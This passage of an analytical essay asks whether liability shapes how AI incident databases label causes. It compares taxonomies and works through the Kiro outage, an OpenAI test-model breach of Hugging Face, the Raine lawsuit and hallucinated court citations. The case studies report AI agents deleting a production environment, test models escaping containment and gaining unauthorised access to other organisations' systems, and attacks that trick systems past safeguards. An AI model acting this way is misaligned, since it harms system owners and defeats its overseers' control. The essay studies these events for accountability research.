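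GMF also has no category for the officers' failure to check the translation. It covers only technical failures, which Paeth and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit for incidents such as deepfake scams, where nothing technical went wrong. The most common "known" failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is generalization failure, with 68 incidents. Legal pressure could not make "operator error" the most common label, because GMF doesn't include it.

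**The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy**, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records whether an incident involved AI harm. This requires an entity that experienced a harm event or issue "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. Two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. The arrest has a harmed person, a harmful event and an AI system, but it is hard to say whether the link was direct enough, because police officers made a decision between the system's behaviour and the harm.

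CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires harm to be "directly linked" to an AI system, is stricter than the AI Incident Database's own test, which requires only that a system be "implicated". These are evidently different claims about causation. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, only 21 of 28 annotated incidents in transport and storage meet CSET's definition, so a researcher who switched to it would lose a quarter of those incidents.

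CSET's current scheme has no general field for the cause, although Pittaras and McGregor noted broad causative factors, such as a robustness failure, in the version they reviewed in 2022. The closest thing to a record of the operator's role is now the system's level of autonomy:

- *Level 1:* the system acts without simultaneous human oversight.
- *Level 2:* the system acts, but a person is watching and can override it.
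- *Level 3:* the system makes a suggestion, and a person chooses whether to follow it.

Facebook translated the post without anyone watching, which points to level 1. But the police then chose to act on the translation, which looks more like level 3. The label depends on whether the annotator considers the translation or the arrest. CSET's team reduced such disagreements by refining its definitions and examples, but Paeth and colleagues report that it couldn't eliminate them.

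MIT's causal taxonomy is the only one of the three that records a main cause. It has codes for entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). A coder would probably label the arrest "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment". One who thought the officers' failure to check mattered more would have to choose "human" instead of "AI", because the scheme allows only one entity.

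The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows these codes for 988 incidents:

| Code | Most common value | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, 699 | human, 281 | 8 |
| Intent | unintentional, 560 | intentional, 416 | 12 |
| Timing | post-deployment, 958 | pre-deployment, 22 | 8 |

"Entity" is defined by what a source *presents* as the main cause, so the figures of 71 per cent for AI systems and 28 per cent for people don't establish how often each causes incidents. MIT's researchers designed the scheme to sort descriptions of AI risks in published documents, where recording the presented cause was reasonable. Applied to incidents, the scheme may preserve a company's or journalist's explanation without showing whose it was.

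The "human" code also combines people whom a liability rule would treat differently. It covers choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using a system improperly. A developer's engineer and a careless nurse would both be coded "human", so the code wouldn't change if a liability rule shifted the blame from one to the other.

An incident attributed to AI can still be intentional. There are 416 intentional incidents, but only 289 in which the main entity is human or "other". If each incident has one code of each type, at least 127 are both intentional and attributed to AI. In some of these, a person may have used an AI system to cause harm on purpose.

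A language model assigns the MIT codes, and AIID pages mark them as "Machine-Classified". The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model's codes match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' codes match each other, and says an article with the details is forthcoming. As with human coders, a close match doesn't rule out a shared bias. The Initiative advises treating patterns in the data as indicative.

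In the title of *Incident 359*, the AI Incident Database's editor wrote that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter "cited" errors in their automated systems as the cause of blocking pro-Palestinian posts. The word "cited" makes clear that the companies supplied this explanation. A short code such as "AI" for the main cause would omit that information.

### How much of the database has a cause code?

No taxonomy covers the whole AIID. When the database held a little over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with GMF codes and 214 with CSET codes, or roughly a quarter each. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reported that the database held more than 1,200 incidents in 2025, and incident numbers had reached at least 1836 in 2026. Unless annotators have coded many more incidents since Paeth's count, each scheme now covers little more than a tenth of the database.

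The 988 incidents with MIT codes on the AIID's site are a little over half of that total, though MIT's own tracker covers more. The method that takes the least work has therefore produced the most cause codes, but those codes contain the least detail about who did what. GMF's labels are more detailed, but a comparison between countries could soon have too few cases. A researcher who started with 188 incidents and kept only medical ones from two countries, before and after a legal change, might have a handful left.

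### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

The AIAAIC Repository covers a wider range of harms, including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. The mistaken arrest meets this definition. A similar event that a company settled confidentially before any reporter heard of it would not, so it would be left out of the database and nobody would assign it a cause.

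The OECD monitor counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. An event that could plausibly lead to such harms is a "hazard". The arrest would be an incident, because a translation error led indirectly to a man losing his liberty. Nobody would have to decide whether Facebook or the police contributed more, since an indirect link is enough.

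The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The same use of AI at work could therefore count as this type of harm in one country but not in another with different labour laws. That would change which events enter the OECD's monitor, even if every cause label were accurate.

Language models sort the news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). They also write a short justification, which the OECD site marks as "[AI generated]". In one entry, about manipulated sexual images of minors, the justification describes the event as a violation of human rights and of laws protecting minors. Few people would dispute that, but in a less obvious case a reader could mistake the generated legal conclusion for an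 official finding.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that because so much AI harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some events wrongly probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That may be true of totals, but the argument doesn't apply to the share of incidents with a particular cause. That share can be too high if incidents with other causes are more likely to stay secret.

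## Who is named when the cause of an AI incident is disputed?

In four recent cases, the people involved disagreed publicly about the cause, so a reader can compare their labels with those in the databases. Each case happened under one set of legal rules, so none can prove that liability rules distorted the labels. But the cases can show whether the databases recorded the label that suited a party legally, and whether that party had other reasons to prefer it.

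### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, which can take actions on a user's behalf, make changes to the system. The sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

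Amazon seems to have faced little legal risk. Customers might have had a claim under their contracts, but Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon built and ran Kiro and employed the engineers, so any customer claim would have been against Amazon whether a person or the software caused the outage. Calling it "user error" couldn't make anyone else pay for it.

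The label might be more useful to Amazon in a later dispute. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports its statement that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". If Kiro deleted a customer's system, a record of always treating permissions as the user's responsibility would help Amazon. There is no evidence that Amazon was thinking about this.

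Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. It added that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent made it in this case.

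The two accounts overlap. One of the newspaper's sources said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so the staff who blamed Kiro also described a decision by engineers. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted. Both accounts could be true, with excessive permissions making the deletion possible and Kiro initiating it. Amazon's internal report on the cause might settle the question, but the company hasn't published it.

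"User error" is also an odd name for misconfigured access, since the person who set the permissions may not have been the one using Kiro. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that "AI or not", the agent probably shouldn't have had so much access without that review. The new rule suggests a weakness in how Amazon organised the work, but it doesn't prove the label was false, because a company can sensibly add a check after one person's mistake.

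The databases mostly put the cause on the software:

| Part of the record | Cause it gives |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, description | the agent's deletion, then Amazon's denial |
| AI Incident Database, MIT code | AI, unintentional |
| OECD monitor, generated explanation | malfunction of the AI system |

The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes Amazon's claim that the cause was user error and "not AI", but the MIT code for the main cause cannot record a denial. The explanation in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) gives no evidence that the coding tool, Kiro, malfunctioned. An agent that uses the permissions it was given may be working as designed. The OECD's summary also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although Amazon says the problem was that its access controls allowed them.

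The AI Incident Database attaches five reports to the incident: Amazon's statement, three news articles about the Financial Times story and a blog post. The Financial Times story itself isn't included, so four of the five appear to depend largely on the same anonymous sources. The blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), could lead a coder to either answer. It opens by attributing the outage to an AI bot's decision, "Not a human engineer", but later calls the permissions that Kiro inherited "the root cause".

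A large company with a press office published its preferred label, but neither database adopted it as the main cause. That counts against the simplest version of the liability hypothesis, in which databases adopt the wording of the party with the most to lose.

Reputation also explains Amazon's wording better than liability does. In October 2025, a more serious outage at the same division lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Fortnite. Amazon blamed a bug in its own automation software, according to Engadget, even though it probably had more legal exposure than in December because more customers lost service. The software involved in the December outage was a product that Amazon was selling by subscription and wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use every week. But these are only two outages, and Amazon may have described each one accurately.

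In a later episode, a cause label changed inside the company. After a series of failures on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026, staff prepared a document for a meeting about them. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also reports Amazon's reply that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki.

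That explanation involves an engineer, an agent and an old wiki, and resembles the case of the nurse who follows a wrong dose from the hospital's software. Amazon also described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and as a "user error" that its systems had allowed to spread, according to Fortune (2026). A database editor who saw only this second description would have no reason to record the agent's advice.

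The deletion is good evidence that a cause can disappear from a document before outsiders see it, but the reason for the deletion is unknown. Someone may have feared a lawsuit or embarrassment, or thought the phrase was wrong.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

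OpenAI's legal position was unclear at first. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Lawyers began to ask whether a company could be liable under the act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). An article on the legal site Mondaq suggested that negligence might fit better, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. The choice of cause label therefore mattered. A court could compare the decision described by "OpenAI removed the safeguards" with a standard of care, but "the model did it" describes only an event that nobody intended.

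The parties gave different causes over the next four months:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent and said it didn't know which model was behind it.
- On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.
- A coalition of state attorneys general blamed OpenAI's failure to test and deploy its technology responsibly.
- On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

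Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to OpenAI's announcement. He argued that describing an agent as acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thought the models' independence was real, and said that as far as anyone could tell the system had carried out the hack "all by itself". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes both.

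Cools and Shea-Blymyer disagree less than they seem to. Cools describes who created the conditions for the breach, while Shea-Blymyer describes how much humans directed the models during it. If the breach required both weakened safeguards and a model that chose its own target, both are causes. But Cools also says that the models followed specific instructions, although they apparently decided on their own to target Hugging Face.

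The timing makes it hard to attribute OpenAI's wording to fear of liability. Hugging Face, the victim, had already blamed an autonomous agent when it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI adopted that description and added its own name, which gave any future plaintiff a defendant, although it seems to have had no legal duty to name itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the breach to argue for better rules on sharing information. Describing the agent as autonomous would also have been of limited use in a Californian damages claim, because the state bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Cools could still be right that the description softened public criticism.

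Public officials had their own reasons for naming the company. A state can't sue a model, so a complaint has to describe something that OpenAI did. OpenAI described models that escaped during a test, while the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released". One of the two models was already on the market, but OpenAI was still testing the more capable one internally.

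California claims that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up the profits they produced, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This again changes the named cause, from one company's decisions to a problem with the technology. That explanation helps OpenAI, but it could also be true. Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed within weeks of the breach that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

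Outsiders know a good deal about the breach. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces METR's statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the published account noted. A separate group later reconstructed the agents' activity from traces the agents had left, and OpenAI said those findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

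California's complaint describes a less cooperative company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI "thwarted" its inquiry and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of external messages. If that is right, OpenAI gave access to investigators whose work it could redact but withheld information from an office that could sue it. A company worried about discovery would do the same, and this is the best evidence in the case that liability had an effect. For now it is one side's allegation, and it concerns what OpenAI disclosed, not which cause it named.

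The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) lists OpenAI as both a developer and a deployer, and as a harmed party alongside Hugging Face. It had no cause codes in late November 2026. Its 12 reports include three from the two companies and a New York Times article about two employees who had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about security. Readers could trace the causes back to management decisions from the attached articles, but would probably attribute the incident only to the models if they read just the title, "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure".

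The OECD monitor has two entries for the same breach. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated the day before OpenAI came forward, gives an autonomous agent as the cause. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to a "malfunction during testing" and a failure of containment. A researcher who counted entries would count this breach twice and might file it under two causes. The "malfunction" label is debatable because OpenAI said the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to achieve a narrow testing goal, and software that pursues its assigned goal too far hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

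### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025). They also allege that the company's design choices encouraged dependence on the chatbot and that its safeguards failed. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before his death.

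As the defendant, OpenAI had an obvious legal interest in the cause. In August it offered condolences and announced plans for stronger safety measures. On 25 November it told the court that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse", while the family blamed "deliberate design choices".

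In American product law, a maker can often avoid or reduce liability by showing misuse, meaning that the injured person used the product in a way the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen. A plaintiff will answer that the use was foreseeable and that the design should have allowed for it. A teenager confiding in a chatbot might count as misuse because it broke the company's terms, or as ordinary use that any developer should have expected.

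The liability hypothesis would predict the change between August and November, since OpenAI described the same death differently once it had to answer a lawsuit. But the August condolences weren't a statement about causes, so OpenAI may not have changed its mind. Court procedure also contributed, because a defendant who leaves a defence out of its formal answer risks losing it, so lawyers usually plead every defence that might apply. The word "misuse" in a court filing is therefore weak evidence of what the company's engineers believe. OpenAI's account may also be partly right, because a long history of suicidal thoughts could have contributed to the death along with the chatbot's replies.

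No court appears to have ruled on the cause of Raine's death. The wider litigation was still growing at the start of December 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI at that time. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

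The word "misuse" also appears in the MIT classification that the AI Incident Database displays, but as part of a category called "Malicious actors & misuse". The language model that coded Raine's case instead put it under "Overreliance and unsafe use" and gave the main cause as "AI", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025). The same record therefore has one code that describes the user's behaviour and another that identifies the software as the main cause. A researcher could count this death as either unsafe use or AI-caused harm and still report the database accurately.

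"Unsafe use" is fairly close to OpenAI's defence, but the category's wording comes from MIT's general scheme for AI risks. If the model worked from the original account, which the editors added three months before OpenAI filed its answer, the company can't have influenced the choice of category much. Anyone who found the same words in a court filing and a database might wrongly conclude that one had affected the other.

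The lawsuit did affect whether and when the incident entered the database. Raine died on 11 April 2025, and the AI Incident Database added the incident on 26 August, the day his parents sued. The description follows the family's account, with "allegedly" and "reportedly" throughout, as the editors' rule for pending claims requires. It still doesn't mention OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death, although the editors have since attached the company's statement about such lawsuits. The description in the Kiro entry includes Amazon's denial. Amazon published it the day after the story appeared, so the editors had it when they created the entry in April 2026. If a company waits to respond in court, the description may follow the plaintiff's account and omit the company's.

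The OECD's account of Raine's death became more certain without a verdict. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) presents a family's allegation. By April 2026, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) stated as fact that ChatGPT had given Raine encouragement related to self-harm and had failed to trigger safety protocols. Its explanation adds that "use by a minor directly led to" his death and mentions a "malfunction or design failure". News coverage that month concerned his mother's campaign for new legislation, so the language model may have reproduced the certainty of the articles it was summarising.

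### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly given judges legal authorities that an AI model made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and submitted at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

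In these cases, whoever filed the document bears the legal risk. A judge can fine a lawyer or dismiss a claim, but the company that made the chatbot isn't before the court. The filer has a duty to check, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions new court rules that spell this out by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

This exposure gives lawyers a reason to mention the AI. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case will look dishonest if a person invented it, and perhaps only careless if ChatGPT did. The lawyers in *Mata* said they had used the chatbot because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Sullivan & Cromwell blamed both AI errors and its own failed review. Both explanations were probably true as well as convenient. Other filers may prefer to hide their use of AI, and then the judge has to infer it from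 the fake citations.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main list of these incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on material an AI invented. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, though he makes some exceptions where courts discussed AI use without confirming it. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software. Some of the 729 additions may be older decisions he found later, so the increase doesn't measure how quickly the problem is growing.

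The list has columns for the "Party Using AI", the tool, the sanction and any fine. It has no column for what the tool's developer did, such as whether the company warned users about invented cases. That makes sense for a record of court decisions, since judges seldom need to examine the software. But the software varies in ways that matter for prevention. Even specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering produced false material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library cites. A lawyer who has paid for such a tool may reasonably expect better, but still has a duty to check.

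Here the label and the legal rule match more closely than in the other three cases. The rule determines which events enter the list, which party gets a column and what the judge's account covers. Nobody had to misdescribe anything, since the filer did submit the false citations. Charlotin's summary of *Mata* also shows that a sanction is a poor measure of causation. The judge fined the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the false citations, so the $5,000 reflects their conduct after the error as well as the error itself. If courts could also penalise developers, the list would probably contain more information about the software. If that information led Charlotin or other coders to give the same filings a different cause, that would be liability distortion as defined earlier.

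People without lawyers account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quoted in October 2025, so the list is not just a record of careless lawyers. They also face different penalties from lawyers, who risk fines and professional sanctions. An Australian court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal but imposed neither.

Charlotin's database allows a comparison between lawyers and people representing themselves, who make similar errors but have no licence to lose. In five early entries, from April to June 2023, Charlotin names ChatGPT as the tool in both cases involving lawyers. In the three involving people without lawyers, the tool is unidentified or the use of AI is only implied. Five cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and judges may have questioned the lawyers more closely. A researcher could check the full list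 for the same gap and read the decisions to see whether lawyers blame the software more often than people representing themselves do.

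## Do the AI records as a whole show an effect of liability?

Nobody has shown that liability affects the AI records as a whole, and the totals published so far couldn't reveal even a large effect. No study appears to have compared the cause labels that similar AI incidents receive under different legal systems. In the closest experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors could first assign part of the fault for a harm to an AI system. In a second phase, fault moved from the AI system to the victim or the user, and rescaling everyone's share in proportion didn't explain the shift.

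One participant gave an AI system 35 per cent of the fault for deleting files, but added that the system could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it. This resembles the dispute over Amazon's Kiro. If coders behave like these jurors, they would tend to name users more often when a database's list of possible causes leaves out the AI system. But coders are supposed to apply written definitions of a cause rather than judge fault as jurors do.

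### What the totals count

The MIT codes in the AI Incident Database list a human as the main cause of 28 per cent of incidents. That share has risen every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The rise could mean that companies have learned to blame their users to avoid liability.

Scams explain the trend better. An earlier MIT AI Risk Initiative overview attributed 35 per cent of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57 per cent of those from 2025. Most incidents in that category were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Since the "human" code covers fraudsters as well as careless operators, its share can rise without any increase in operator error. The share of intentional incidents has also risen each year since 2021, which more scams would explain but more "operator error" labels wouldn't, because operators' errors are unintentional.

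CSET's 2025 study of harm mechanisms offers a finer breakdown. Its author, Mia Hoffmann, derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, then checked them against a random sample of 200:

- *Harm by design:* the developer built the system to do harm.
- *Misuse:* a user turned the system to harmful ends that the developer didn't intend.
- *Attack:* someone compromised the system, for example by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.
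- *AI failure:* the system made an error, malfunctioned or produced biased output.
- *Failure of human oversight:* the person supervising the system didn't catch or overrule its mistake.
- *Integration harm:* a working system did damage because it didn't suit the setting.

An incident could have several mechanisms. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. In another 48, about a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann couldn't tell from public evidence whether the developer or only the user intended harm, because outsiders rarely know which model someone used or what its maker intended. A court would also want to know who intended the harm. Hoffmann also treated borderline cases as unintentional without evidence that they were intentional, so the number of intentional harms depends partly on that convention.

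Researchers can attribute incidents with a rule that doesn't depend on lawsuits. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used the preferences of 153 workers and 193 developers about how AI should behave in 84 tasks. It attributed an incident to the developers if they had deliberately given the system a trait that workers didn't want. A new liability law could hardly change the rule's results. But the rule can still mislabel incidents, because it doesn't attribute them to developers when workers wanted the same trait, even if that trait caused the harm.

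### Companies that everyone can identify

The simplest version of the liability hypothesis is that companies with something to lose will speak up and blame someone else. *From Incidents to Insights* has the most relevant evidence because it examines what people did after an incident. The researchers used the developer and deployer fields to sort all 962 incidents in their copy of the AI Incident Database by whether each party was known and whether the two were the same. They cleaned the data slightly, for example by counting a deployer listed as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. Both parties were known in 71.5 per cent of incidents and neither in 9.4 per cent. In almost 45 per cent, the same organisation had built and deployed the system.

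The researchers then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one report tagged "response". The database defines a response as a public, official statement from a party allegedly responsible for the system. Editors had tagged 163 reports, but only five met the definition. The other 158 contained reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers, or remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from the company.

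Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. The researchers conclude that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't lead to more accountability. The shortfall is weak evidence for this, because there were only 48 incidents with responses, and chance could explain why 16 of them were of this kind rather than the proportional share of about 22. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29 per cent of those with responses, three times their share of the database. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but the responses came from people other than the developer or deployer. For instance, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the 21 tagged responses covered the actions of parents, the school, the police and legislators.

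Some identifiable companies shifted blame. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis turned out to make far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, accused of running AI-generated articles, said a contractor had supplied them and given assurances that humans wrote them. But for most identifiable companies, the editors tagged no statement.

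Worry about legal discovery would also lead a company to stay silent. Legal pressure could sometimes end that silence. Seven incidents with responses involved harm to users and an organisation that had both built and used the system. In three of them, the researchers credit legislators with holding the organisation to account, including through existing trade and data laws. Since liability could make a company blame others, say nothing or admit a problem, none of these outcomes supports the hypothesis that liability had an effect.

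The study doesn't test cause labels either. The researchers coded who built the system, who used it, who suffered and who replied, but not why the incident happened, and they didn't compare legal systems. They did notice that blame can shift without a change in the law. People usually blame the driver when an automated car crashes, but after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists blamed Tesla. The researchers saw this in a group of crashes involving emergency vehicles. The same liability rules presumably applied whatever the car hit.

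A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit. It used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with one news article for each. A language model extracted the reported responses and classified 6,893 entries. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of these, depending on the repository, and denial or avoidance in only 3.3 to 4.4 per cent. The low figure for denial or avoidance doesn't show that companies rarely contest blame, because the scheme is meant to count a legal defence as part of the lawsuit. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, for example, would probably add to the legal total. Companies that say nothing also seldom make the news.

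In one of their checks, which bears more directly on cause labels, a second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 13 per cent of the statements unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful statements had dropped a hedge or an attribution. If the same happens to accounts of causes, "the company said the user was careless" could become "the user was careless" even if nobody at the database has a stake in who is blamed.

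### Explanations that don't involve liability

Even if a researcher found that a larger share of the cause labels were assigned to operators in one country than in another, at least seven things other than liability rules could produce the difference.

Journalists choose surprising or controversial events, and lawsuits give them something to write about. Popchanovska and colleagues think the news over-reports lawsuits and fines compared with companies' internal repairs. If news selection explains the gap between the countries, the gap should shrink when researchers use only events that companies must report regardless of press interest, such as certain crashes of automated cars.

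Fame affects which companies appear in the records. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the deployers named most often in the AI Incident Database were Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36) and Google (28). If fame explains these counts, a company's count should rise with its press coverage and number of users, and an obscure company with the same legal exposure should appear much less often.

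The language of the reports also matters. The same study found that 46.9 per cent of AIAAIC's incidents were in the United States, against 6.5 per cent in Britain and 5.9 per cent in China, and the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English. A Korean accident may therefore get its label from a short English summary. If language explains the label, adding reports in Korean should change it even though Korean law hasn't changed.

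When technical detail is missing, the people labelling an incident may choose whichever cause is easiest to see from outside. Even compulsory reporting wouldn't recover logs that nobody kept, and Paeth and colleagues add that a developer may not know how a customer had configured the developer's model. If people attribute incidents to operators because the evidence is thin, they should do so less often when incidents are well documented, whatever the liability rule.

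Paeth and colleagues also show that editors can't always say what counts as one incident. A single entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Another covers an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Many events can therefore become one entry when they are part of the same investigation or class action, which changes the percentages even if every label is right.

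Coders disagree even when they have the same text. Two annotators working for Popchanovska and colleagues chose identical sets of labels for only 27 per cent of 300 entries, although their sets usually overlapped. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models coded ten incidents. On the causal codes, every model matched the experts' agreed answer more often than the experts had matched each other. Random disagreement should make a real difference between countries harder to see, but it should not create a consistent difference where none exists. A change of coder is a bigger problem. The Initiative plans to reclassify the whole collection with a newer model, and anyone who compares the old codes with the new ones could mistake the effect of the new model for the effect of a new law.

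Finally, people may really behave differently under different laws. CSET describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. In some states the police can see the underlying data without a warrant, and doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score even when a patient needs the drug. The law has changed what these doctors do, so a record that blames them for over-relying on the software could be accurate. If behaviour explains a difference between countries' records, investigators who have full evidence and don't know which law applied should find the same difference.

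### Recoding files without the legal material

An effect of liability would be more specific, because the label would change with the legal setting even if the event didn't. A researcher could test part of this with existing records.

1. Collect the articles, statements and official reports on 400 incidents.
2. Make a second version of each file without the complaints, court papers and settlement news, and cut any passages in the articles that describe them.
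3. Choose at random which version of each file the coders will see, so that 200 files keep the legal material and 200 lose it.
4. Ask coders who don't know the purpose of the study to label the main cause, using written definitions.

Suppose the coders name the operator in 60 per cent of the files with legal material and 48 per cent of those without. These figures are invented. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is

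0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 0.12 ± 0.097,

or about 2 to 22 points. Chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect would remain very uncertain. Two points would hardly matter to a regulator, while 22 could change which problem looks most urgent. With 200 files in total instead of 400, the same difference would have an interval from about −2 to 26 points, which includes no effect at all. The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent. If dozens of files concern Tesla, or one coder labels half of them, the real uncertainty is greater.

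Coding mistakes would make the effect look smaller. If coders mislabel 10 per cent of cases in each direction, whichever version they read, a true difference of 15 percentage points would appear as 15 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 12.

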